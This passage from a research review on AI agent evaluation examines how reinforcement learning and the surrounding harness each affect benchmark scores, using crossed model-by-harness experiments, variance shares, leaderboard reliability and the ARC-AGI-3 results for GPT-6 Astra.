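The KARL experiments include searches of up to 200 steps on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions. GLM 4.5 Air failed some of the training-set questions in all 16 attempts, and the developers removed these before training. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 37.2% of them in some attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish that training expanded the model's capabilities, since a model has a 44% chance of failing all 16 on a question with a true success rate of 5%. On a biomedical task with much shorter searches, the best of two attempts after training scored higher than the best of 16 before.

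*KARL* also tests where the improvement on BrowseComp-Plus comes from. When a search history becomes too long, the agent has to compress it and continue from the shorter version. The developers had one model search and another compress. With the starting model in both roles, the score was 44%. Using the trained model only for searching raised it to 46%, using it only for compression raised it to 54%, and using it for both raised it to 57%. Most of the gain thus came from better decisions about what to keep, a skill that a short question would hardly test.

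Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, applied reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter coding model. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data and supplied the 1,700 training tasks. The model's score rose from 31.0% to 43.4% on DeepSWE, which tests adding new features to existing software. On SWE-Marathon, whose projects have time limits of up to ten hours, it solved 5 of 20 tasks, up from 1.

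The starting model often came close to completing the tasks it failed. Its median failed run on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case, it built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place, so 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model put them in the right place. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" more than new knowledge of software.

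They ran each benchmark only once with the trained model, so the scores don't show whether training made new tasks solvable or made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve. Scores also vary between runs. Their own run of the starting model on DeepSWE scored 26.5%, below the public figure of 31.0% that they used as the baseline.

Training also shortened runs in both projects. The median fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE, and from 50 to 20 in the BrowseComp-Plus training data. Training in the loop therefore does not always lead to the need for many turns that Zhu and colleagues observed.

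### New successes from old steps

On the five bridge questions that only the model trained with reinforcement learning solved, the starting model's first search had usually found the intermediate name. The starting model then repeated the original question, wrote too narrow a query or picked the wrong name, while the trained model copied the right name into its second search. If the starting model did this in 1.6% of attempts, it would still have a 36% chance of failing all 64 attempts, so a question can look newly solvable even though the starting model could already take every step.

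Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern on Terminal-Bench. Under the starting model, the trained model's individual actions were not much less likely than the starting model's own. But the trained model's successful runs, taken as a whole, were about 10⁹⁹ times as likely under the trained model as under the starting model. That ratio applies to the exact wording of long runs, so it greatly overstates how unlikely the starting model is to succeed by some other route.

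Reinforcement learning doesn't always teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models had to solve chains of small algebra problems, passing each answer to the next. When the earlier supervised fine-tuning (SFT) included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning produced no improvement, even though the models could solve the individual parts. The paper notes that this conflicts with earlier work in which reinforcement learning did teach models to combine existing skills.

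*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studies Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than in training and combine operations in arrangements they hadn't practised. Some arrangements remained difficult even though they had the same number of nested steps as easier ones. The models had therefore learned more than how to write longer solutions, but they hadn't learned a fully general way of combining steps.

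These results are a good reason to treat combining steps as a separate capability. If it came automatically with the individual steps, the models in *Select and Improve* wouldn't have needed examples of it. Earlier training can then get credit for the steps, and reinforcement learning in the loop for combining them reliably. This also fits Li and Liu's account, in which a series of unlikely steps can form a barrier that ordinary sampling rarely crosses.

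The case for a new capability is weaker if a simple instruction has the same effect as the training. For the five bridge questions, one could tell the starting model to copy the name from the first result into its second search. If it then solved them reliably, it was already able to combine the two searches, and reinforcement learning mainly made the instruction unnecessary.

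## Experiments that cross models with harnesses

If an added instruction can sometimes substitute for reinforcement learning, a model's score depends on its harness (the software around it) as well as its training. Running one model in two harnesses shows how the change affects that model, but the effect may differ for another model. In a *crossed design*, every model runs in every harness on the same tasks, preferably several times. Researchers can then estimate the effects of the model and the harness, and see whether the effect of one depends on the other.

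### Splitting the variance

Take the average score y of model m in harness h on repeat run s, and write it as

yₘₕₛ = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + εₘₕₛ

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect αₘ is the model's average over all harnesses minus μ, and the harness effect βₕ is the harness's average over all models minus μ. The interaction γₘₕ is what remains of the pair's average after subtracting μ, αₘ and βₕ, and ε is the difference between a single run's score and its pair's average. If every pair has the same number of runs, the sums of the squares of αₘ, βₕ, γₘₕ and ε over all runs add up to the total variation in the scores. Dividing each sum by the total gives the shares that papers report.

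An invented case with one run per pair shows what the shares can hide:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Model B | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Average | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Both harnesses average 55, so the harness effect is zero. But a researcher who used only harness 1 would find model A 30 points ahead, and one who used only harness 2 would find model B 10 points ahead. The model effects are +5 and −5, which contribute 4 × 5² = 100 to the sum of squares. Each of the four scores differs by 10 points from the value the main effects predict, which contributes another 4 × 10² = 400. The model therefore accounts for 20% of the variance, the harness for 0%, and the interaction between them for 80%.

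### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often affects scores more than the choice among comparable frontier models. They reason from control theory that, because the harness controls what the model sees and remembers, staying on track and recovering from errors over many steps are properties of the harness, and a better model cannot make up for missing feedback.

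A model with a shell can rerun the tests and keep notes in a file whether or not the harness tells it to, if its training has given it those habits. A harness that offers no way to run tests holds back every model, but only experiments can settle how much real harnesses differ.

The thesis can also mean two different things. Zhang and colleagues define harness variance (HV) as the variance of one model's scores across harnesses, and model variance (MV) as the variance of different models' scores in one harness. They write that a crossed experiment would refute the thesis if average MV exceeded average HV. Elsewhere they assert that the harness effect and the interaction together are larger than the model effect. In the invented case, HV is 100 for both models, while MV is 225 in harness 1 and 25 in harness 2, an average of 125. The thesis is therefore false in the first sense, but true in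 the second, because the harness effect and the interaction together are four times as large as the model effect.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, prove why this can happen. With N runs in total, and SS for each sum of squares,

average HV = (SS_harness + SS_interaction) / N

average MV = (SS_model + SS_interaction) / N

The interaction enters both averages, so which one is larger depends only on the two main effects. The other version of the thesis attributes the whole interaction to the harness, although it belongs just as much to the model. The same problem arises when deciding which layer to subtract first.

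For their own experiment, Zhang and colleagues ran three models twice in each of three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with at most 50 steps per run. The minimal harness kept the whole history in the input, returned raw error messages and never retried a failed tool call. The improved one summarised older steps, offered fewer tools and retried. The full one added self-checks, detection of repeated actions, and a way to return to an earlier state. These are the average percentages of tasks solved:

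| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

In this experiment, the thesis holds in both senses. Going from the minimal to the full harness added 8.5 to 13 points, while the best and worst models in any one harness were only 2.5 to 5 points apart. Average HV was 18.48 and average MV 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. A calculation from the averages in the table attributes 87.6% of the variance to the harness, 2.9% to the model and 9.5% to their interaction.

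The evidence for changes in ranking is weaker. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals among nine comparisons of two models across two harnesses. Three of the six depend on half-point gaps that were ties in the first run. The choice of tasks also matters. If two models get different results on 20 of 100 tasks, chance alone can easily put them 8 points apart, which is more than any gap between models in the table.

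### What goes into the grid

The ratio of 7.8 also reflects how Zhang and colleagues chose the models and harnesses. They picked three models with nearly equal scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6) and built three harnesses that differed as much as possible in the respects they thought important. Choosing similar models is legitimate because the thesis covers only comparable models, but the small model variance is partly a result of that choice.

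The ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses are included. Leaving out the minimal harness lowers it from 7.8 to about 3.3. If we instead add a hypothetical fourth model that scores 20 points below GPT-5.4 in every harness, the ratio falls to 0.24, even though the harnesses are just as useful to the original three models as before. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that 7.8 is universal, and they acknowledge that the field has no agreed way to measure how different two harnesses are.

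*MedicalHarness*, from October 2026, has a broader grid. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five existing harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks, for 8,025 runs. The models have between 26 and 120 billion parameters. The harnesses include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding agent that shares little but its name with the 2021 Codex model. The tasks fall into four groups, and these are the shares of variance in percent:

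| | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2 | 5.3 | 9.5 | 12.0 |
| Finding facts in long patient histories | 47.4 | 25.4 | 14.4 | 12.8 |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4 | 9.6 | 14.1 | 39.8 |
| Hospital and insurance websites | 73.2 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Average | 57.5 | 12.4 | 11.9 | 18.2 |

Harness and interaction together come to about a quarter, and the model effect is more than twice as large. This is nearly the opposite of the other grid's result, but these models are much further apart in performance. One of them, Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B, scored close to zero on the data workflows and the websites in every harness. The choice of models also affects the results within this study. For finding facts in patient histories, the ratio of HV to MV is 0.64 with all five models and 1.45 with the three in Wang and colleagues' main comparison.

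Some of the measured interaction is probably noise, because each pair has only three runs and chance variation in their average appears as interaction in the formula. In a grid of this size, noise alone should produce an interaction share of about 0.32 times the run-to-run share. For the data workflows, that is 12.7%, nearly all of the 14.1% in the table. Averaged over the four groups, it is 5.8%, about half of the reported interaction. Subtracting this noise and making a similar but smaller correction to the harness effect lowers the combined share from about 24% to about 17%.

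A harness's share also depends on its settings. Wang and colleagues mostly kept the defaults but changed those that would have stopped a harness from finishing the tasks. ZeroClaw, for example, normally loses its list of tools after about 11 rounds of tool use, so they raised that limit to 200. With the original limit, the harnesses would probably have differed more.

Much of the harness's effect was on whether the agent answered at all. For the calculations and the patient histories, Wang and colleagues compared how much the five harnesses varied in answering rate and in score on the questions all five had answered. The answering rate varied more in nine of ten comparisons. It differed by as much as 54 percentage points, while scores on the shared questions usually differed by 2 to 6 points. With the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, ZeroClaw hit the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs,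 and runs that end without an answer give little evidence of what the model knows.

### Small shares, large effects

Two other studies report much smaller shares for the harness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on questions from four safety benchmarks, either directly or through one of three harnesses, and scored 60,112 responses. The harness explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

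Despite the small share of variance, one harness, map-reduce, lowered the proportion of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points overall. A substantial effect can explain a tiny share of the variance when the outcomes are single yes-or-no results. If one harness gives a safe answer 45% of the time and another 55%, the choice of harness explains only 1% of the variance in individual answers, because each harness gives a mix of safe and unsafe answers. The pooled rates that Gringras reports for the four conditions imply a share of about 0.4% when calculated this way, so the published figure very likely also describes variance in individual answers. *MedicalHarness* first averages over tasks, which removes most of the variation between individual answers, so the two percentages are not comparable.

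Opposite effects on different models can also cancel out in the average. On a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with an opinion the user has expressed, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The change pooled over models was 0.4 points. This is close to the invented case, with a harness effect near zero and large effects on particular models.

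Map-reduce has the model split a question into parts, answer each part in a separate call and combine the results. This usually dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so the separate calls answered an open-ended question. Gringras found that this change of format can move measured safety by about 5 to 20 points even without a harness, though the two formats also had different graders. At least part of the harness effect therefore comes from a change in the test. The other two harnesses, which left the question whole, each moved the overall rate by 0.8 points. One of them was a tool-using loop, but the model called a tool in only about a quarter of its logged runs, so the loop often had little chance to affect the result.

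For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) built Corral, a set of simulated research tasks in eight scientific fields, and recorded over 25,000 runs by three models in two harnesses. The abstract attributes 41.4% to the base model, by which they mean the finished model without its harness, and 1.5% to the harness. In the analysis itself, the 41.4% is attributed to reasoning ability, which they estimated from each model's answers to separate questions in each field. They attributed a further 30.1% to the field and the breadth of the task.

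Corral gives good evidence that these models differed more than these harnesses did. But GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more than a year apart, and the two harnesses, ReAct and structured tool-calling, are both plain loops around the model. That comparison is too narrow to support the conclusion that work on harnesses can't repair the agents' reasoning. In a second, more relevant experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues put steps from earlier successful runs into the agent's history, an extreme form of help from a harness. In fields where the task was mostly carrying out a known procedure, one or two such steps were enough to raise the score above that of ordinary runs. In fields that required forming and testing hypotheses, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

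### A ranking that flips

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, found large interactions between model and harness on CORE-Bench v1.1, a set of 39 tasks in which an agent has to rerun a published paper's code and report a result. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort scored 94.9% in Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, a harness built on open-source software. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code, so GPT-5.4's low score in CORE-Agent does not mean that the harness is bad in general.

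The study isn't fully crossed, since no Claude model ran in Codex CLI, for example. Still, both models ran in CORE-Agent and in OpenCode, another open-source harness, which gives a real version of the invented table:

| | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84.6 | 51.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | 82.1 | 100 |

The interaction between model and harness accounts for just over half of the variance in these four scores, the model for about 43% and the harness for about 5%. GPT-5.4 ran at high reasoning effort in OpenCode and medium in CORE-Agent, but in Codex CLI that difference changed the score by only 2.5 points, so it probably explains little of the 33-point drop. However, each score comes from a single run.

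The logs show part of what went wrong. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 got 56% of its answers by looking at a rendered figure, compared with 1% in Codex CLI, where it mostly read the code's output. Reading a figure worked well when the paper's code had run cleanly, but when the agent did it because it had given up on the code, it was right only about half the time. Opus 4.6 also read figures more often in CORE-Agent than in Claude Code, but less often than GPT-5.4 did.

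A model can also get the same average score in two harnesses while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task in at least one harness. Nadgir and colleagues infer that the harness changes which tasks a model can solve. They may be right, but two runs in the same harness would also differ on some tasks, and taking the best of several attempts raises any score, as pass@k does. Repeated runs within each harness would show how much of the disagreement comes from changing the harness.

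### Can a leaderboard rank models?

Interactions limit what a leaderboard can say, as Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out for 22 agent benchmarks and 30,859 runs. Their measure of reliability runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how far a ranking would survive a new draw of tasks and harnesses. In simplified notation, for a ranking of models,

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MH/h + V_R/(t·h))

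V_M is the variance from consistent differences between models, V_MT the variance from particular models doing better on particular tasks, V_MH the variance from particular models doing better in particular harnesses, and V_R the remaining variance. The numbers of tasks and harnesses are t and h. Harness effects that help every model equally don't appear, because they don't change the ranking.

Adding tasks shrinks only the terms divided by t. If the variances in the invented case, 25 for the model and 100 for the interaction, were the true ones, a leaderboard with one harness and unlimited tasks would have a reliability of 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2. Using ten harnesses would raise it to about 0.71.

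On the real leaderboards, the reliability for ranking complete systems, each a fixed model in a fixed harness, was between 0.935 and 0.994. For ranking the models alone, it was between 0.148 and 0.841, depending on the benchmark. Unlimited extra tasks of the same kind would have added at most 0.097. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two harnesses would agree on the order of the models, with results from 0.151 to 0.852. Runs that are nearly conclusive for choosing a finished agent can therefore be almost useless for determining which model is better.

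The low figures are uncertain because the nine leaderboards with published details had only two or three harnesses each, and many combinations of model and harness were missing. That is little data for estimating an interaction. But whatever the exact values are, adding another thousand tasks to a benchmark that has used only one harness can't fix the problem.

Combining benchmarks is another option for ranking models across many kinds of work. Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. The gain comes from averaging out models' strengths on particular benchmarks, so it doesn't help when the only question is which model is best at software repair.

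### Moving decisions from the harness to the model

All these grids compare whole harnesses but don't show how much of the task each one performs. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) moved that work from the harness to the model in steps. In their benchmark, ComtradeBench, an agent must download every page of a set of trade records, remove duplicates and summary rows, retry when the server fails, and submit the result.

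In the original harness, software handled retries, paging, cleaning and submission, and the model filled in a few blanks. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring was also faulty. It checked only the format of the submission and the agent's own report about it, so invented records scored the same as correct ones.

At the next level, the harness still did the paging and wrote the file, and the model decided only whether to retry after a fault or skip the page. This should have isolated that decision, but the models never chose to skip in 120 runs, so the results couldn't show how well they choose. At the last level, the model did everything, including writing out the cleaned records. Eight models using that harness scored from 0.974 (Claude Fable 5) to 0 (Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B) with a scorer that compared their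 records with the true ones.

A test of seven models under all four combinations of old and new harness and scorer showed that both changes were necessary. In the original harness, the models' submissions were byte-for-byte identical, so no scorer could have distinguished them. The old scorer gave credit for a neat report even when the model had failed.

The zeros may not reflect bad decisions. A weak model might make sensible decisions about retries and cleaning but fail to copy out a long list of records, and the last level can't distinguish between these failures. Still, the experiment is a strong reason to be cautious about variance shares. The model effect was zero under the original harness because that harness left no room for the models to differ, which makes it good for a user who wants trade data but useless as a test of models.

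### Where interactions come from

The ComtradeBench harness made all models' results look similar. Interactions between model and harness arise when a harness supplies something one model lacks and another already has, or requires something only some models can do.

To study such cases separately, Wang and colleagues built a small harness, MH-Lab, in which they could switch off one feature at a time, and tested two models in it. Without the feature that keeps a written plan in view, GPT-OSS-120B stopped after a median of 63 turns on the website tasks instead of 176.5, and its score fell from 0.18 to about zero. Qwen3.6's score didn't change, and it apparently kept going without the plan.

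Another variant hid the tools behind a search function and required the model to call them through a special command. Both models often found the right tool and then called it directly by name, which the harness rejected. Qwen3.6 did this in 95 of 96 calculation runs, used three times as many tokens and ended with the same score. GPT-OSS-120B's average score fell in all four groups of tasks. The largest drop was 0.15, on the websites, though that figure varied a lot between runs.

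Training inside a particular harness is another plausible cause. A model that has practised for thousands of runs with one set of tool names, error messages and stopping rules may come to depend on them. The agents trained by Zhu and colleagues depended on one such rule. They were trained with a generous turn limit and then did worse than before with a quarter of the turns. GPT-5.4's success in Codex CLI, its developer's own harness, also fits this explanation.

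But the developer's harness isn't always the best one. Opus 4.6 solved all 39 CORE-Bench tasks in CORE-Agent and 36 in Claude Code. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, did best in Anthropic's Claude Code in all four parts of *MedicalHarness*. On the website tasks, it scored 0.26 there and 0 in OpenAI's Codex CLI, where its runs used about a fortieth as many tokens. The short runs suggest something stopped them early, perhaps a mismatch in how the model called the browser tools.

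None of these comparisons isolates training, because a developer can also adapt the harness to the model. A direct test would train two copies of one model, each in a different harness, and run both copies in both harnesses. If each copy did best in the harness it had trained in, beyond any general advantage of one copy or one harness, training would be the cause of that difference. A third copy trained in many harnesses would also be worth adding, since NVIDIA's midtraining recipe already mixes trajectories from more than ten harnesses.

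### One harness, a grid or full disclosure

The simplest remedy is to run every model in one public harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this as valid, and some leaderboards already do it. It removes harness differences from the comparison, and anyone can repeat it. But the resulting ranking holds only for that harness. In the invented case, standardising on harness 1 would put model A 30 points ahead, and every laboratory that repeated the test would get the same result. A minimal harness isn't neutral either, because it favours models that have learned to plan and check their work without help.

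A crossed design shows whether the ranking depends on the harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend at least two models and two harnesses that differ in some way likely to matter. Their whole grid of 1,800 runs cost only about $216 in model fees, though longer tasks would cost far more. Two harnesses are enough to expose a reversal like the one on CORE-Bench, but too few to estimate how often reversals happen. Publishing every score in the grid is also better than publishing a single ratio or set of shares, since readers can then drop the models or harnesses that don't concern them and recalculate.

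For a developer deciding which part of a harness to keep, switching off one feature at a time is more useful than either. The developer also needs to check that the feature was active. In the *MedicalHarness* runs with full-length context windows, automatic summarising started only 2% to 5% of the time, so comparing whole harnesses in those runs gives little evidence of its value. When Wang and colleagues limited the input to about 65,000 tokens, removing automatic summarising cut Qwen3.6's website score by 0.39.

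A published score should at least come with a description of the harness used. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "harness card" that lists, among other things, the step and time limits, the tools, the handling of old context, the retry rules and any checks on the output. The card lets others repeat a test and notice when two scores came from different conditions. Some harnesses are difficult to document even to this extent. Claude Code updates itself, so Wang and colleagues could only ensure that the version stayed the same throughout each model's tests.

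However, a card can't include scores that nobody measured. If the developer of model A reports 70 in harness 1 and the developer of model B reports 60 in harness 2, with every setting disclosed, a buyer can choose between the two systems. But working out how much of the 10-point difference comes from the models also requires the scores for the other two pairings, 50 and 40.

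## Published scores of deployed systems

Testing each model in each harness requires access to both, and separating the effects of pretraining from those of later training requires the checkpoints in between. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely release those checkpoints. They sell access to a finished system, so outsiders have to work from its final scores.

Final scores can show what a new model adds in the same harness, or what a new harness adds to the same model. But no set of final scores can show how much of a new model's gain came from pretraining and how much from post-training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 post announcing its flagship model, jointly credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work.

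### ARC-AGI-3: one model in two harnesses

Astra is an unusually good case for studying the harness, because the nonprofit ARC Prize ran it in two of them on the same test. That test, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced, consists of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Each level earns

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the number a good human tester needed on a first attempt. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level. A total of 62.7% could therefore come from finishing every level with about 26% more actions than the human, or from matching the human on some levels and never finishing the rest.

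ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much private reasoning the model writes before it answers. The scores come from the 55 "semi-private" games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to developers' servers during a test. The values in the last column are calculated by subtraction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
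|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and provides no tools. Its prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and should try to win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), written in July about the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model kept a record of recent moves and any notes in its visible replies.

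The Provider Adapter harness uses two features of OpenAI's interface. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and it summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning (OpenAI calls this "compaction"). Neither harness includes an explanation of the games.

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. Effort moves the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but only 3 in the adapter, where nearly every score is too close to the maximum to vary much. In the standard harness, Astra also did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning reasons in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

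Runs with the adapter cost between $17,332 and $23,457, while those in the standard harness cost between $26,098 and $49,791, so extra computation doesn't explain the adapter's advantage. A model that has to work out the game again on every turn uses a lot of tokens.

### Crediting the model or the system

The case for crediting the model starts with the older one. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two features, and its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra's adapter score is more than twice that, so the features alone can't account for it. These are the nearest figures to a complete grid:

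| | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history summarised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 38.3 (public games) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |

If Sol would also have scored 38.3% on the semi-private games, replacing Sol with Astra added 55 to 62 points and changing the harness added 31 to 37, depending on which change is counted first. This assumption is rough, because different organisations ran the tests and Sol did worse on the semi-private games than on the public ones in the standard harness. A lower score for Sol would make Astra's estimated contribution even larger.

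The adapter also contains nothing about ARC-AGI-3. In a response reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet objects to harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can turn on. In early testing, ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but left it at 0.0% in another game. A harness like that supplies a strategy that happens to suit some games, whereas the adapter raised Astra's score across games that OpenAI's engineers weren't supposed to have seen.

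OpenAI also says that it trains its models with their private reasoning retained. If so, the standard harness removes reasoning that Astra was trained to use, and its lower score partly reflects a mismatch between model and harness, as it would for a base model tested in a chat template.

The case for crediting the system is that Astra's weights don't change during a game. Anything it learns about a new game has to be carried in its input, and the harness determines what is kept from one turn to the next. The same weights scored 17.5% in one harness and 98.0% in the other at low effort. A customer whose software drops the private reasoning should expect a score closer to 17.5%. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should manage with the standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down.

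The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the commercial version of this argument, that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system while OpenAI sells a model. That overstates the difference, since the article itself says the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call. Human testers could also remember their earlier thoughts as they played, which weakens the claim that the standard harness is the fairer comparison with people.

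By Harding and Sharadin's standard, reliable success in one harness is enough to credit the model with a capability, provided the harness doesn't supply the answer. Remembering its own reasoning doesn't give a model the answer to an unfamiliar game, so the 99.9% is good evidence of Astra's capability. But the weights don't explain the gap of 36 to 81 points between the two harnesses at equal effort, since they were the same in both.

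NVIDIA reported a still larger jump with Claude Opus 5. Its agent system, AVO, adds a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. With Opus 5 it scored 100 on the public games, compared with about 30% for the model in ARC Prize's test. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because the reasoning setting and the rest of the set-up also differed. The two scores also come from different games. Performance on public games is a poor guide to performance on new ones, and ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Another harness, VISTA, had already finished the same 183 levels with Opus 5, using 7,542 actions to AVO's 6,624, so finishing them did not require AVO's particular design.

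### Comparisons that change two things at once

After Astra's launch, a widely shared comparison put its score at 99.9% and Sol's at 7.8%. The Next Web, which had also published the comparison, later pointed out that the scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That is still a large improvement, but 37 points of the original 92-point gap came from changing the harness and the effort setting.

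The Decoder's headline in July also compared scores measured under different conditions. OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol was on the public games with OpenAI's settings, while the 30.2% for Opus 5 was ARC Prize's own result on the semi-private games. The official comparison may also have been uneven. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already offered. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but considers it acceptable if the report states the settings and the cost.

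Effort settings create a less visible mismatch. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 played ARC-AGI-3 only at high effort because the testing window was short. Astra leads it by 32.5 points when Astra runs at maximum effort and by 24.6 when Astra also runs at high effort. Even the second comparison is like for like only if "high" produces a similar amount of reasoning in both companies' models.

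ARC Prize now promises to label the harness for every ARC-AGI-3 result. But as of late November 2026, the summary table in its *Results* gives one score per model and doesn't identify the harness. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, so the column evidently mixes results from different harnesses. GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 all score above 97%, but the table doesn't show how much of each result depends on the developer's own memory features.

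### Same-model gaps on other benchmarks

Before 2025, outsiders could rarely do even a simple comparison of several models in one harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a Princeton project usually called HAL, found only two of its benchmarks on which anyone had already run four or more of its models in the same harness. The project then tested nine models on nine benchmarks, with 21,730 runs in all, for about $40,000.

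HAL often has scores for one model in more than one harness. For example, TinyFish's *What a benchmark score actually contains* reports that Claude Opus 4 scored 64.9% in one harness and 57.6% in another on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026) collected 64 such pairs, mostly from HAL, and found a median gap of 15.6 points and a maximum of 48.

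Those figures probably overstate the typical effect. The gaps are absolute values, so chance alone produces a positive median. On a benchmark with 50 tasks, for example, if two harnesses each had a 50% chance of solving every task, the median gap between independent runs would be about 7 points. People also tend to write a second harness when the first has done badly.

Princeton University's *HAL* site reports that, in its best-known gap, Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench in a harness based on Claude Code than in HAL's own CORE-Agent, "especially after fixing a few grading errors". Part of the improvement therefore came from corrected grading. Nadgir and colleagues reported 82.1% for Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent on a later version of the benchmark, which also suggests that the harness doesn't explain the whole gap.

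Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, wrote in *Why benchmarking is hard* (2025) that changing the harness changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The effects in controlled comparisons also vary widely. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found a gap of up to 28 points within one model, while *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports gaps of 0 to 8 points in success but up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task.

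Newer models can produce gains of a similar size or larger without a new harness. In ARC Prize's official test, GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% in March 2026, GPT-5.5 later scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and Astra scored 62.7% in September. A small gain in one harness, such as the one between the first two scores, can mislead. A harness that discards what the model has learned may hide progress until the model takes notes well enough to work around it.

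### Converting gains into training compute

Points on different benchmarks aren't comparable, and neither are points at the bottom and top of one benchmark. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues proposed a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain* (CEG). It is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's pretraining compute to get the same improvement as a later enhancement:

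CEG = C* / C

Here C is the compute that went into the enhanced model, and C* is the compute of a model that reaches the same score without the enhancement.

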